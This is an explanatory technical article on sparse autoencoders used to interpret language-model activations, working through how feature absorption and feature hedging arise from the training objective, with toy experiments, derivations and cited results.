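# Feature absorption and feature hedging: how the training objective distorts sparse dictionaries

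## Sparse autoencoders and what they are meant to recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that a person can understand. These parts are often distorted, and two kinds of distortion recur regularly. In feature absorption, the unit for a general concept fails to activate wherever a unit for a more specific concept activates in its place. In feature hedging, a single unit mixes several correlated concepts. Both errors can lower the loss that SAE training minimizes, so better optimization alone does not remove them.

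### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it represents each token by an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Interpreting this list one number at a time, neuron by neuron, mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

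The linear representation hypothesis proposes a different unit. On this view each concept the network uses has its own direction in the space, and an activation is a weighted sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present:

$$x = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + c_3 f_3 + \dots$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $f_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $c_i$ is the strength with which that concept is present, which is zero for nearly all concepts on any one token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that the activation for the token "Canada", for example, may be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on. Some of the evidence for the hypothesis predates current language models. In word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

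A network seems to need far more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks exploit this to store more features than they have dimensions, which they named superposition. Superposition causes interference, because when two directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of the other.

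Whether it is useful for a network to store more features than it has dimensions depends on how often the features occur. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Rare features are seldom present at the same time, so their overlap causes little interference.

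*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a feature in superposition is useful only to the extent that something can read its value despite the interference. Later layers of the network do this with weights that training has fitted for the purpose. A researcher has only the activations and must work out from them both the features' directions and how strongly each feature is active.

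### The autoencoder and its loss

Two papers from the autumn of 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), applied SAEs to this problem. An SAE has one hidden layer, and it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the latents, the SAE's hidden units. Each latent has an encoder direction, which is one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The encoder measures how far the activation points along that direction, adds a bias, and passes the result through the nonlinearity $\sigma$, which sets most latents to zero. Each latent also has a decoder direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. If the latent is active, the decoder adds that direction to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, scaled by the latent's value.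 The decoder also adds the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ to every reconstruction. Most SAEs don't constrain a latent's two directions to be the same, so the direction used to compute when it fires can differ from the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

The decoder directions together form the dictionary. The number of latents is the width, and the average number active on one input is the L0. Widths vary by orders of magnitude. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4.

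The encoder is deliberately simple. Recovering the exact terms of a sparse sum from their total is computationally intractable in general, but there are more sophisticated approximate methods than this encoder. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because they scale badly and partly out of worry that a strong method might extract features the network itself cannot use.

Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss of the form

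$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes activity among the latents, with a strength set by the coefficient $\lambda$. The third, which some designs omit, revives dead latents, meaning those that have stopped firing. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when no countermeasures were used.

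None of these terms measures whether a latent matches a concept. Researchers hope that the most efficient way to reconstruct activations from few parts is to use the parts the network itself uses, but this isn't always true. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that activates a single latent per input. Because it has one latent for every possible direction, it reconstructs activations perfectly without revealing anything about structure.

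### Four ways to impose sparsity

The most direct penalty would be the number of active latents, but a count changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The original SAEs therefore used the L1 penalty, the summed size of the latent activations, together with a ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations. Suppose a single latent points exactly along a feature of strength $c$, and its decoder direction has length one. The loss is then $(c - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = c - \lambda/2$, so the latent's activation is always below the true strength. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, discusses this shrinkage at length. It also notes that the length of the decoder directions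 has to stay fixed, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors long.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is the actual number of active latents. Because this count has no useful gradient, training uses a statistical approximation of one.

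TopK has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, and its main training loss is the reconstruction error alone. A token with little content therefore gets as many latents as a complicated one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this rule by keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs. Their SAE used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, the SAE instead keeps the activations above a fixed threshold.

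| Rule | Latents that stay active | Sparsity term in the loss | How the user sets L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All with a positive value | $\lambda$ times summed activation | Indirectly, through $\lambda$ |
| JumpReLU | All above their own threshold | $\lambda$ times number active | Indirectly, through $\lambda$ |
| TopK | The $k$ largest on each input | None | Directly |
| BatchTopK | The $n \times k$ largest in a batch | None | Directly, as an average |

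TopK and BatchTopK SAEs are still pushed to be sparse, because they limit how many latents can fire. *Priors in Time* (2025) writes BatchTopK as minimizing the reconstruction error subject to an average of exactly $K$ active latents. This kind of constraint has a multiplier that plays the same role as $\lambda$. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one shared across the batch. "Sparsity penalty" can therefore mean a term in the loss or, more loosely, any limit on how many latents fire. The distinction matters when identifying the cause of a problem, because a tight limit can still cause problems in an SAE with no penalty term.

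### Features, latents and how features relate

A feature is a concept that the network represents, whether or not any SAE finds it. A latent is a hidden unit of an SAE, and it may match one feature, a mixture of several, or none. We need both terms to describe cases where an SAE gets a feature wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make this distinction in *Sparse but Wrong*, but older papers often use "feature" for both, and the Gated SAE paper uses it only for the SAE's learned directions.

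The term "feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the third, though they admitted it is slightly circular. Part of their reason was that the first definition counts "cat plus car" as a feature just as it does "cat" and "car", although it looks like a mixture of the two. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

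Features also differ in how they occur together. Two features form a hierarchy if one, the child, is present only when the other, the parent, is. The token "short" begins with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S", and in the same way "golden retriever" is a child of "dog", which is a child of "animal". Correlation is looser. Positively correlated features appear together more often than chance would have it, and anti-correlated features less often, as "French poetry" and "Harry Potter" presumably do. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, define the cases by conditional probabilities, and used these values in their experiments:

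| Relation of feature 2 to feature 1 | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Child of feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Superposition depends on the angle between two features' directions. Features at right angles can still be strongly correlated, because correlation depends on how often they fire on the same input. In the *Feature Hedging* experiments, the two directions were always at right angles, so overlap between them cannot explain any mixing that appeared.

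### Checking an SAE against a known answer

Because nobody has a list of a language model's true features, researchers build artificial data whose features they know. They choose some directions to be the true features and decide how often each fires and with which others. They draw random combinations of these features, add up the directions, and train an SAE on the sums alone. They then compare each latent's encoder and decoder directions with the true features, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

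In the simplest experiment of this kind, from *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) placed four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. The features fired independently, one on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four perfectly. So if the experimenters then change only the firing pattern, making one feature fire only alongside another, any distortion must come from that change.

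*Sparse but Wrong* adds two reference points, which are the true L0 (the average number of true features that fire per input) and the ground-truth SAE, which the experimenters build by hand from the correct directions. When a trained SAE learns wrong directions, comparing its loss with the ground-truth SAE's helps explain why. A higher loss means that training missed a better solution, while a lower loss means that the objective itself favours the wrong directions.

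Data with a handful of orthogonal features is much simpler than a language model's activations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scaled the method up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with superposition, correlation and 128 hierarchies of parent and child features. It recommends SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE that fails when every feature is a linear direction by construction is unlikely to do well on a real model. Success on synthetic data is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows the right number of features or strength of correlation, and real networks may contain structure that nobody has thought to simulate.

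### Probes, precision and recall

For real language models, researchers fall back on concepts they can label themselves. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations with labelled examples, such as tokens marked by whether they start with S. Because the probe is trained with labels and the SAE is not, the probe serves as a benchmark for how well a single direction can pick out the concept. A k-sparse probe, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines as a linear classifier with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients, can use only a few neurons or latents. Setting $k = 1$ tests whether any one latent tracks the concept on its own.

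Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. Suppose a text contains 100 tokens that start with S, and a latent fires on 80 tokens, 72 of which start with S. Its precision is 72/80, or 0.90, and its recall is 72/100, or 0.72. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.80, and it is high only if both are high. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts because a latent that never fires is correct on nearly every token.

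On SynthSAEBench, linear probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAEs peaked at about 0.88. A linear classifier could therefore detect the features almost perfectly, but it was trained on labels, and the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features. SAEs with more active latents (a higher L0) had higher recall and lower precision. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 model, but they warned against using it to infer an ideal L0 because results varied from letter to letter.

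These scores are still proxies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six common measures of SAE quality and found that a version of k-sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable, but even this measure distinguished poorly between variants of the same SAE design.

### The assumptions built into the method

The method assumes that features are linear. The decoder can only add fixed directions in varying amounts, so a concept that the network stored as a curve or a surface would have no latent of its own. The method also assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few of a very large number of features are present on any token. The penalty or the fixed budget builds in this assumption.

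The remaining assumption, which is less visible in the equations, is what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, meaning that each feature can be understood without knowing the values of the others. An SAE builds this in by giving each latent one fixed direction to detect and one fixed direction to add to the reconstruction, whichever other latents are active. For "Canada", this means that "country" and "starts with C" each have a latent that responds only to that feature and adds the same vector whether or not the other feature is present.

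## How absorption arises and why sparsity rewards it

When an SAE absorbs a feature, whether that feature's latent fires depends on which other features are present. Chanin and colleagues, who named the error in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in an SAE trained on Gemma 2. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S, and anyone who looked through its typical examples would label it "starts with S". But it does not fire on "short", where a second latent that responds to variants of that word fires instead.

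In feature absorption, then, a parent's latent stays silent on inputs where a child is present, and the child's latent adds the parent's direction to the reconstruction in its place. Two latents could handle this pair of features in either of these ways:

| | When the latent fires (encoder) | What it adds (decoder) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, latent 1 | The token starts with S | "starts with S" |
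| Faithful, latent 2 | The token is "short" | "short" |
| Absorbed, latent 1 | The token starts with S and is not "short" | "starts with S" |
| Absorbed, latent 2 | The token is "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

Absorption changes either the encoder direction or the decoder direction of each latent, but not both. The parent's latent keeps the right decoder direction, but its encoder changes so that the latent doesn't fire when the child feature is present. The child's latent keeps the right encoder direction, but its decoder direction becomes a mix of the child and parent features. This is only possible because an SAE can set the two directions separately, which is why one proposed remedy ties them together.

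Both versions reconstruct every token equally well. On "sand", latent 1 fires in both and adds "starts with S". On "short", the faithful SAE adds the two directions with two latents, while the absorbed SAE adds their sum with one. The absorbed SAE never adds "starts with S" to the wrong token, because "short" always starts with S. But someone reading the active latents for "short" won't see that the SAE encodes its first letter, even though the reconstruction contains that information.

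### The four-feature experiment

In the toy model described earlier, with four orthogonal features and four latents, the SAE recovered every feature as long as they fired independently. Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 a child of feature 0, so that it fired only when feature 0 did, and changed nothing else. Feature 1 still fired on 5% of inputs and feature 0 on 25%, so the child fired on a fifth of the inputs where the parent did.

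The retrained SAE absorbed the parent (feature 0) into the latent for its child (feature 1). The parent latent's decoder direction matched feature 0 perfectly, but its encoder direction now had a negative component along feature 1, which cancelled the parent's contribution whenever the child was present. The child latent's encoder direction was clean, but its decoder direction was a mixture of features 0 and 1. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

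Only the firing pattern had changed, so neither superposition nor a shortage of latents can explain the mixing.

### Why the L1 penalty favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of setting. Let the parent's direction $f_1$ and the child's direction $f_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors, and let each feature have strength 1 whenever it is present. Both features are present with probability $p_{11}$, and only the parent is present with probability $p_{10}$. The child never appears without the parent. The SAE uses ReLU and has no biases.

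The proof considers a family of SAEs that differ in a single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the degree of absorption. The encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$ of the two latents are

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

At $\delta = 0$ this is the faithful SAE and at $\delta = 1$ the fully absorbed one. Only three kinds of input can occur:

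| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $1$ | $0$ | $f_1$ |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | $1 - \delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$ |
| $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

On the second kind of input, the parent's latent adds $\delta$ less of $f_1$ and the child's latent adds $\delta$ more. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for every $\delta$, so the reconstruction loss does not determine $\delta$.

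The L1 penalty does depend on $\delta$. The two activations sum to $2 - \delta$ when both features are present and to 1 when only the parent is, so the expected sum is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

The expected sum has slope $-p_{11}$ in $\delta$, which is negative whenever the child occurs. The reconstruction loss does not offset this decrease, so full absorption has the lowest total loss in the family for any positive penalty coefficient $\lambda$. With the toy experiment's frequencies, $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, full absorption lowers the expected sum from 0.30 to 0.25.

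One feature of the proof might look like a loophole. The vector $d_2$ gets longer as $\delta$ rises, reaching $\sqrt{2}$ at full absorption, so the child's latent can add the parent's direction at no extra cost in activation. Actual L1 SAEs usually rule this out by holding decoder vectors at length one. But the argument survives the correction. If we rescale $d_2$ to length one, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to add the same vector, and the expected sum becomes

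$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right) + p_{10}.$$

| $\delta$ | Expected sum in the proof | Expected sum with unit-length decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

The sparsity penalty still falls all the way to full absorption, because $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ always grows more slowly than $\delta$. The reduction at full absorption is about 0.029 instead of 0.05. The faithful SAE reaches the point $f_1 + f_2$ along two sides of a square, with a penalty of 2, while the absorbed SAE goes along the diagonal, with a penalty of about 1.41.

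The proof only compares SAEs within one family of weights, so it leaves open whether some other change could make the faithful solution stable. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) largely answers this question for the L1 penalty with unit-length decoder vectors, by deriving a condition that every pair of latents in an optimal dictionary must meet. For latents A and B, the condition uses B's activations, shifted to have mean zero and then scaled so that the lowest value across all inputs is $-1$. The negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range that these values cover on inputs where A is off.

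Suppose A is "dog" and B is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range shrinks to the single value $-1$. The condition then requires a cosine of exactly 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction. A faithful parent and child with different directions can therefore never be an optimum.

Absorption turns the pair into "dog but not labrador" and "labrador", which are never on together. When one is off, the other is sometimes on, so the range now runs from $-1$ up to some positive number. The decoder directions of the fully absorbed pair have a cosine of about 0.71, and its negative, $-0.71$, falls within that range.

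Dorrell's condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the analysis assumes each input gets its best possible activations, whereas a real SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder. But the condition seems to hold in practice. In an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, Dorrell checked 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs, and found no violations on text like its training data. Violations appeared on French, German and computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical, with one latent firing only when another did. So the absence of such pairs on the training text reflects what training optimized for, and is weak evidence about whether the language model itself has hierarchies.

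### Penalties that count latents, and budgets

The L1 penalty rewards each small step towards absorption, because it falls as soon as the parent's latent fires a little less strongly. A penalty on the number of active latents falls only when the latent is fully off. At $\delta = 0.9$ the parent's latent still fires at 0.1, so it counts as one active latent, just as it did at full strength. With the same frequencies as before, the expected count stays at 0.30 for every $\delta$ below 1 and drops to 0.25 at $\delta = 1$. The absorbed solution again has the lower penalty, but this penalty provides no gradient towards it.

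With a JumpReLU threshold, the parent's latent drops to zero somewhat earlier. Once it falls below its threshold it outputs zero, which removes the penalty $\lambda$ but leaves a reconstruction error of $(1-\delta)^2$. Switching off therefore lowers the loss when $(1-\delta)^2 < \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.04$, for example, this happens when $\delta$ is above $0.8$. The sparsity pressure is also less direct than with L1. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues note in the JumpReLU paper, the count penalty provides a gradient only for the thresholds. It can switch off a weakly firing latent, and the reconstruction loss would then train the child's latent to supply what is missing.

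TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption frees an active latent to represent another feature. Suppose an SAE with $k = 2$ receives a token with three features of strength 1: it is "short", it starts with S, and it stands inside a quotation. A faithful SAE can represent only two of these features, which leaves a squared error of 1. An absorbed SAE represents the first two with one latent and the quotation with the other, so it has no error. Absorption therefore lowers the reconstruction loss, but only because $k$ is smaller than the number of features present. The sparsity penalty can be said to cause absorption here only if "penalty" is taken to include a fixed limit on active latents.

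Chanin and colleagues tested this with BatchTopK on 12 orthogonal features. The parent fired on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those, while the other ten features fired independently on 15% of inputs each. The SAE, with $k = 2$, showed the same clear pattern of absorption as the L1 version. (The caption of the corresponding figure gives $k = 12$, but this would hardly limit the SAE at all, so the 2 in the text is presumably right.)

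This follows from the firing rates. An average input contains $0.40 + 0.24 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$ features, slightly more than the budget, so a faithful SAE has to leave something out. Full absorption saves one latent on the 24% of inputs where parent and child are both present, which brings the average down to 1.90, within the budget. With a budget of 3, a faithful SAE could have reconstructed everything and absorption would have gained nothing, so the experiment shows only that a tight BatchTopK budget produces absorption. Real language models presumably contain far more features than any SAE's budget covers, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, whichever rule imposed the sparsity.

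### Partial absorption

So far every feature has had a strength of exactly 1, which makes absorption unusually easy. An absorbing latent adds the parent and the child in a fixed ratio, and this only works if they always occur in that ratio. Chanin and colleagues therefore repeated the four-feature experiment with some variation in the parent's strength (a variance of 0.1). These are some of the resulting activations:

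| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The parent's latent now fires weakly alongside the child's, except when the parent is unusually weak, when it does not fire at all. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. If decoder vectors have length one, a child's latent that supplies the child at strength 1 with an activation of 1.27 must also add about 0.78 of the parent's direction, since $1.27^2 \approx 1^2 + 0.78^2$. The parent's latent supplies the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's true strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75, the child's latent already adds slightly too much of the parent's direction, so the parent's latent has nothing to add. The activations in the second row sum to 1.49, against 2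 for a faithful SAE, so most of the L1 saving remains.

A strict hierarchy isn't necessary either. In another experiment the strengths were all fixed at 1 again, but the child appeared without the parent on 5% of its occurrences:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

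By the same arithmetic, the child's latent includes about 0.3 of the parent's direction. This now causes an error when the child appears without the parent, because the SAE still adds roughly 0.3 of the parent's direction.

Training accepted this error because a small amount of absorption costs very little. In the family of SAEs from the proof, let $p_{01}$ be the probability that the child appears alone. The added reconstruction loss is $p_{01}\delta^2$, and the saving on the penalty is $\lambda p_{11}\delta$. For small $\delta$ the square is always the smaller of the two, so some absorption pays at any positive $\lambda$. The best value is

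$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}},$$

or 1 if this comes out larger. Absorption therefore grows with the strength of the penalty and with how reliably the child implies the parent. This is a calculation for a simplified SAE and shouldn't be expected to predict the activations of a trained one, but it does suggest that absorption should extend well beyond pairs like "short" and "starts with S", where the implication is a matter of spelling, to any pair in which one concept nearly always comes with another.

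Partial absorption is also harder to notice. A parent's latent that fires at 0.67 where it should fire at 1.00 still has perfect recall, so a test that looks only for silent latents would miss the absorption.

### Does training reach the absorbed solution?

Training may not find absorption even though absorption lowers the loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 L1 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The share of features in parent–child pairs ranged from none to all, and the average number of features active per input ranged from four to eight. He counted a merge whenever a latent's decoder direction was close to a weighted sum of two features, as an absorbing latent's direction should be.

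He found no merges, and no SAE recovered all 256 features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the latent that best matched a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with it. The SAEs' latents also fired 10 to 28 times as densely as the true features. Doubling the training time for one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the more usual small batches and across the full range of settings, also produced no merges and no full recoveries.

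Plascencia's plain L1 SAEs, trained on crowded data, failed about as badly without hierarchies as with them, so there were no properly recovered features for absorption to distort. The result is therefore not evidence against hierarchies causing absorption. But it does limit how far the toy results apply, since they describe what happens when an SAE can otherwise find the features.

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) instead attribute absorption to a failure of optimization. They analyse the reconstruction loss without a penalty term and assume that features are so rare that each one nearly always appears alone. In their example, a latent that should fire for four dog breeds fires for only three, and another latent fires for the fourth, border collies. They prove that if an SAE can group sub-concepts under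 their parents, it can also produce a version of this pattern with one sub-concept split off. They connect such patterns to partial minima, where adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss. Training can get stuck there even though a better solution exists.

The two accounts make different predictions about better optimization. If absorption occurs because training gets stuck before reaching the lowest loss, better optimization should help, and Tang and colleagues do report that resetting dead latents during training lowers the final loss. If absorption itself gives the lowest loss, better optimization will only produce it more reliably. For pairs like "short" and "starts with S", the second account looks much stronger. Tang and colleagues treat "dog" as a group of breeds with no direction of its own, and their approximation sets aside inputs on which several features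 are active, though these are the inputs on which absorption reduces the number of active latents. Their theorem also shows only that absorbed patterns are possible, not that training tends to produce them.

### Absorption and feature splitting

Absorption is easily confused with feature splitting, in which one general latent in a narrow SAE becomes several more specific ones in a wider SAE. Chanin and colleagues give a harmless example of splitting from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In one SAE for the model's first layer, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 fires on those that start with a capital "L", but no single latent covers both.

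Together the two latents cover the concept, and each has a simple, accurate label. A k-sparse probe confirms this. Using the best two latents instead of the best one raises the F1 score for "starts with L" by around 0.08, and no further latent adds as much as 0.01. Chanin and colleagues count a rise of more than 0.03 as a split. For the letter N, which a single latent covers, the score barely changes as more latents are added.

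The "starts with S" latent has no such partner. Latents for individual words fire on the tokens it misses, so recovering the whole concept could take one extra latent per missing word. Unlike the two "L" latents, which are spelling latents, the "short" latent responds to one particular word and encodes its first letter along with whatever else the model represents about that word. The typical examples of the "starts with S" latent don't show that it has exceptions or which words they are.

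Dorrell nevertheless argues that splitting and absorption are fundamentally the same. Splitting replaces a parent with a set of mutually exclusive children, and absorption does the same with one extra category, "none of the other children". This seems right as a description of the optimum, because in both cases the SAE avoids firing a general and a specific latent together. But the difference matters to people using the SAE, who might have chosen a category like "starts with a capital L" themselves but would have to discover "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words" by checking.

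### Another meaning of absorption

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" for something close to the reverse, where the child features disappear rather than the parent. They study families such as "fruit", with the children "apple", "banana" and "pear", and ask when an SAE will represent several active children by their shared parent direction alone.

In their model the parent has direction $v$, and each child is $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ is the part unique to that child and $\alpha$ is its size. All these directions have length one and are at right angles. When $k$ children are active, the activation is

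$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i,$$

with $S$ the set of active children. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. An SAE with one latent per child has no error and pays $\lambda k$. An SAE with only a parent latent pays $\lambda$ once, but misses all $k$ of the unique parts, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda + \alpha^2 k \le \lambda k, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

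With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and four active children, the threshold for $\lambda$ is $1/3$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 1.2 with separate children and 1.3 with the parent alone. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the losses are 1.6 and 1.4, so the parent alone gives the lower loss.

This trade sacrifices accuracy for sparsity, whereas absorption in the original sense loses no accuracy when the hierarchy is strict. The formula also doesn't cover a token like "short", which involves a single child. At $k = 1$, using the parent alone always gives a higher loss, whatever $\lambda$ is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold doesn't predict latents that skip part of their concept, and they attribute this behaviour to the dynamics of L1 training. The BatchTopK experiment shows that the behaviour doesn't require an L1 penalty.

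Their synthetic tests support the formula within its own setting. Across 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, the point at which the parent became the better option on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children was always within 15% of the prediction. This test compared the two options directly, so it mainly checks the arithmetic. Training is a harder test, in which TopK SAEs switched within one budget step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the unique parts.

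The results on a real language model are mixed. Zhang and colleagues used public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open model, and took families of nouns from WordNet, a lexical database. In their first test, which they preregistered, they fed in the children one at a time and measured how often a family's examples shared the same strongest latent. They predicted that this share would correlate with the estimated threshold at $-0.6$ or lower, but the correlation over 50 families was $+0.41$. Part of the problem was that the estimate used the size of the family instead of the number of active children, which was one in these inputs.

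They then developed a new measure, which compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the parent and the children. After controlling for family size, they found correlations in the predicted direction, $-0.68$ at layer 6 and $-0.93$ at layer 11. On held-out families, with the measure frozen, the correlations were $-0.61$ and $-0.91$, well outside what they obtained from families with shuffled children.

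The held-back families make pure overfitting unlikely, but the measure defines the parent's direction differently at layers 6 and 11, and the layer-6 definition did no better than chance at layer 11. When Zhang and colleagues added the parent's direction to the model's activations, the model's preference for the parent category rose by the same median amount as when they added a child's direction, so the intervention doesn't distinguish a parent feature from its children.

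## How hedging arises when an SAE has too few latents

Absorption needs two latents, one for the parent and one for the child. If a narrower SAE has a latent for the parent but none for the child, only the parent's latent can reconstruct any of the child's direction. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues showed that this latent becomes a mixture of parent and child, and that correlated features can mix in the same way even without a hierarchy between them. They named this error feature hedging. Like a hedged bet, the mixture adds a small error on many inputs and removes part of a large error on a few.

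Suppose an SAE has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", and a fifth of the dogs in its training text are labradors. The "dog" latent will then add roughly "dog" plus a fifth of "labrador". This adds some unwanted "labrador" on a sentence about a poodle and too little on a sentence about a labrador.

A latent hedges when it includes parts of correlated features that the SAE cannot represent separately. In this example, that happens because the SAE has too few latents. The post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* shows that an SAE with enough latents can also hedge if too few of them are allowed to fire at once.

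Chanin and colleagues think nearly all SAEs trained on language models meet the conditions for hedging. Even extremely wide SAEs seem to miss some features, and almost every feature is probably correlated with at least one other.

### Hedging and absorption compared

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | The sparsity penalty, or a tight limit on active latents | The reconstruction loss, when there are too few latents |
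| Which features have latents | Both | Only one of the two |
| Effect on a latent's two directions | One is distorted and the other stays correct | Both take on roughly the same mixture |
| Effect of a wider SAE | More absorption | Less hedging |
| Relation between the features | A hierarchy, or something close to one | Any correlation, positive or negative |

The last row is slightly looser than the comparison in *Feature Hedging*, which lists hierarchy as a requirement for absorption. In the earlier experiment where the child appeared without its parent on 5% of its occurrences, the SAE still partly absorbed the parent, so a near-hierarchy seems to be enough.

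The same parent and child features can produce either hedging or absorption, depending on the SAE's width. If the SAE has one latent for both features, that latent's encoder direction has a positive component along the child, so it fires more strongly when the child is present. If the SAE gains a second latent for the child, the parent latent's component along the child becomes negative, and the parent latent stops firing when the child is present. Making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption will therefore increase hedging.

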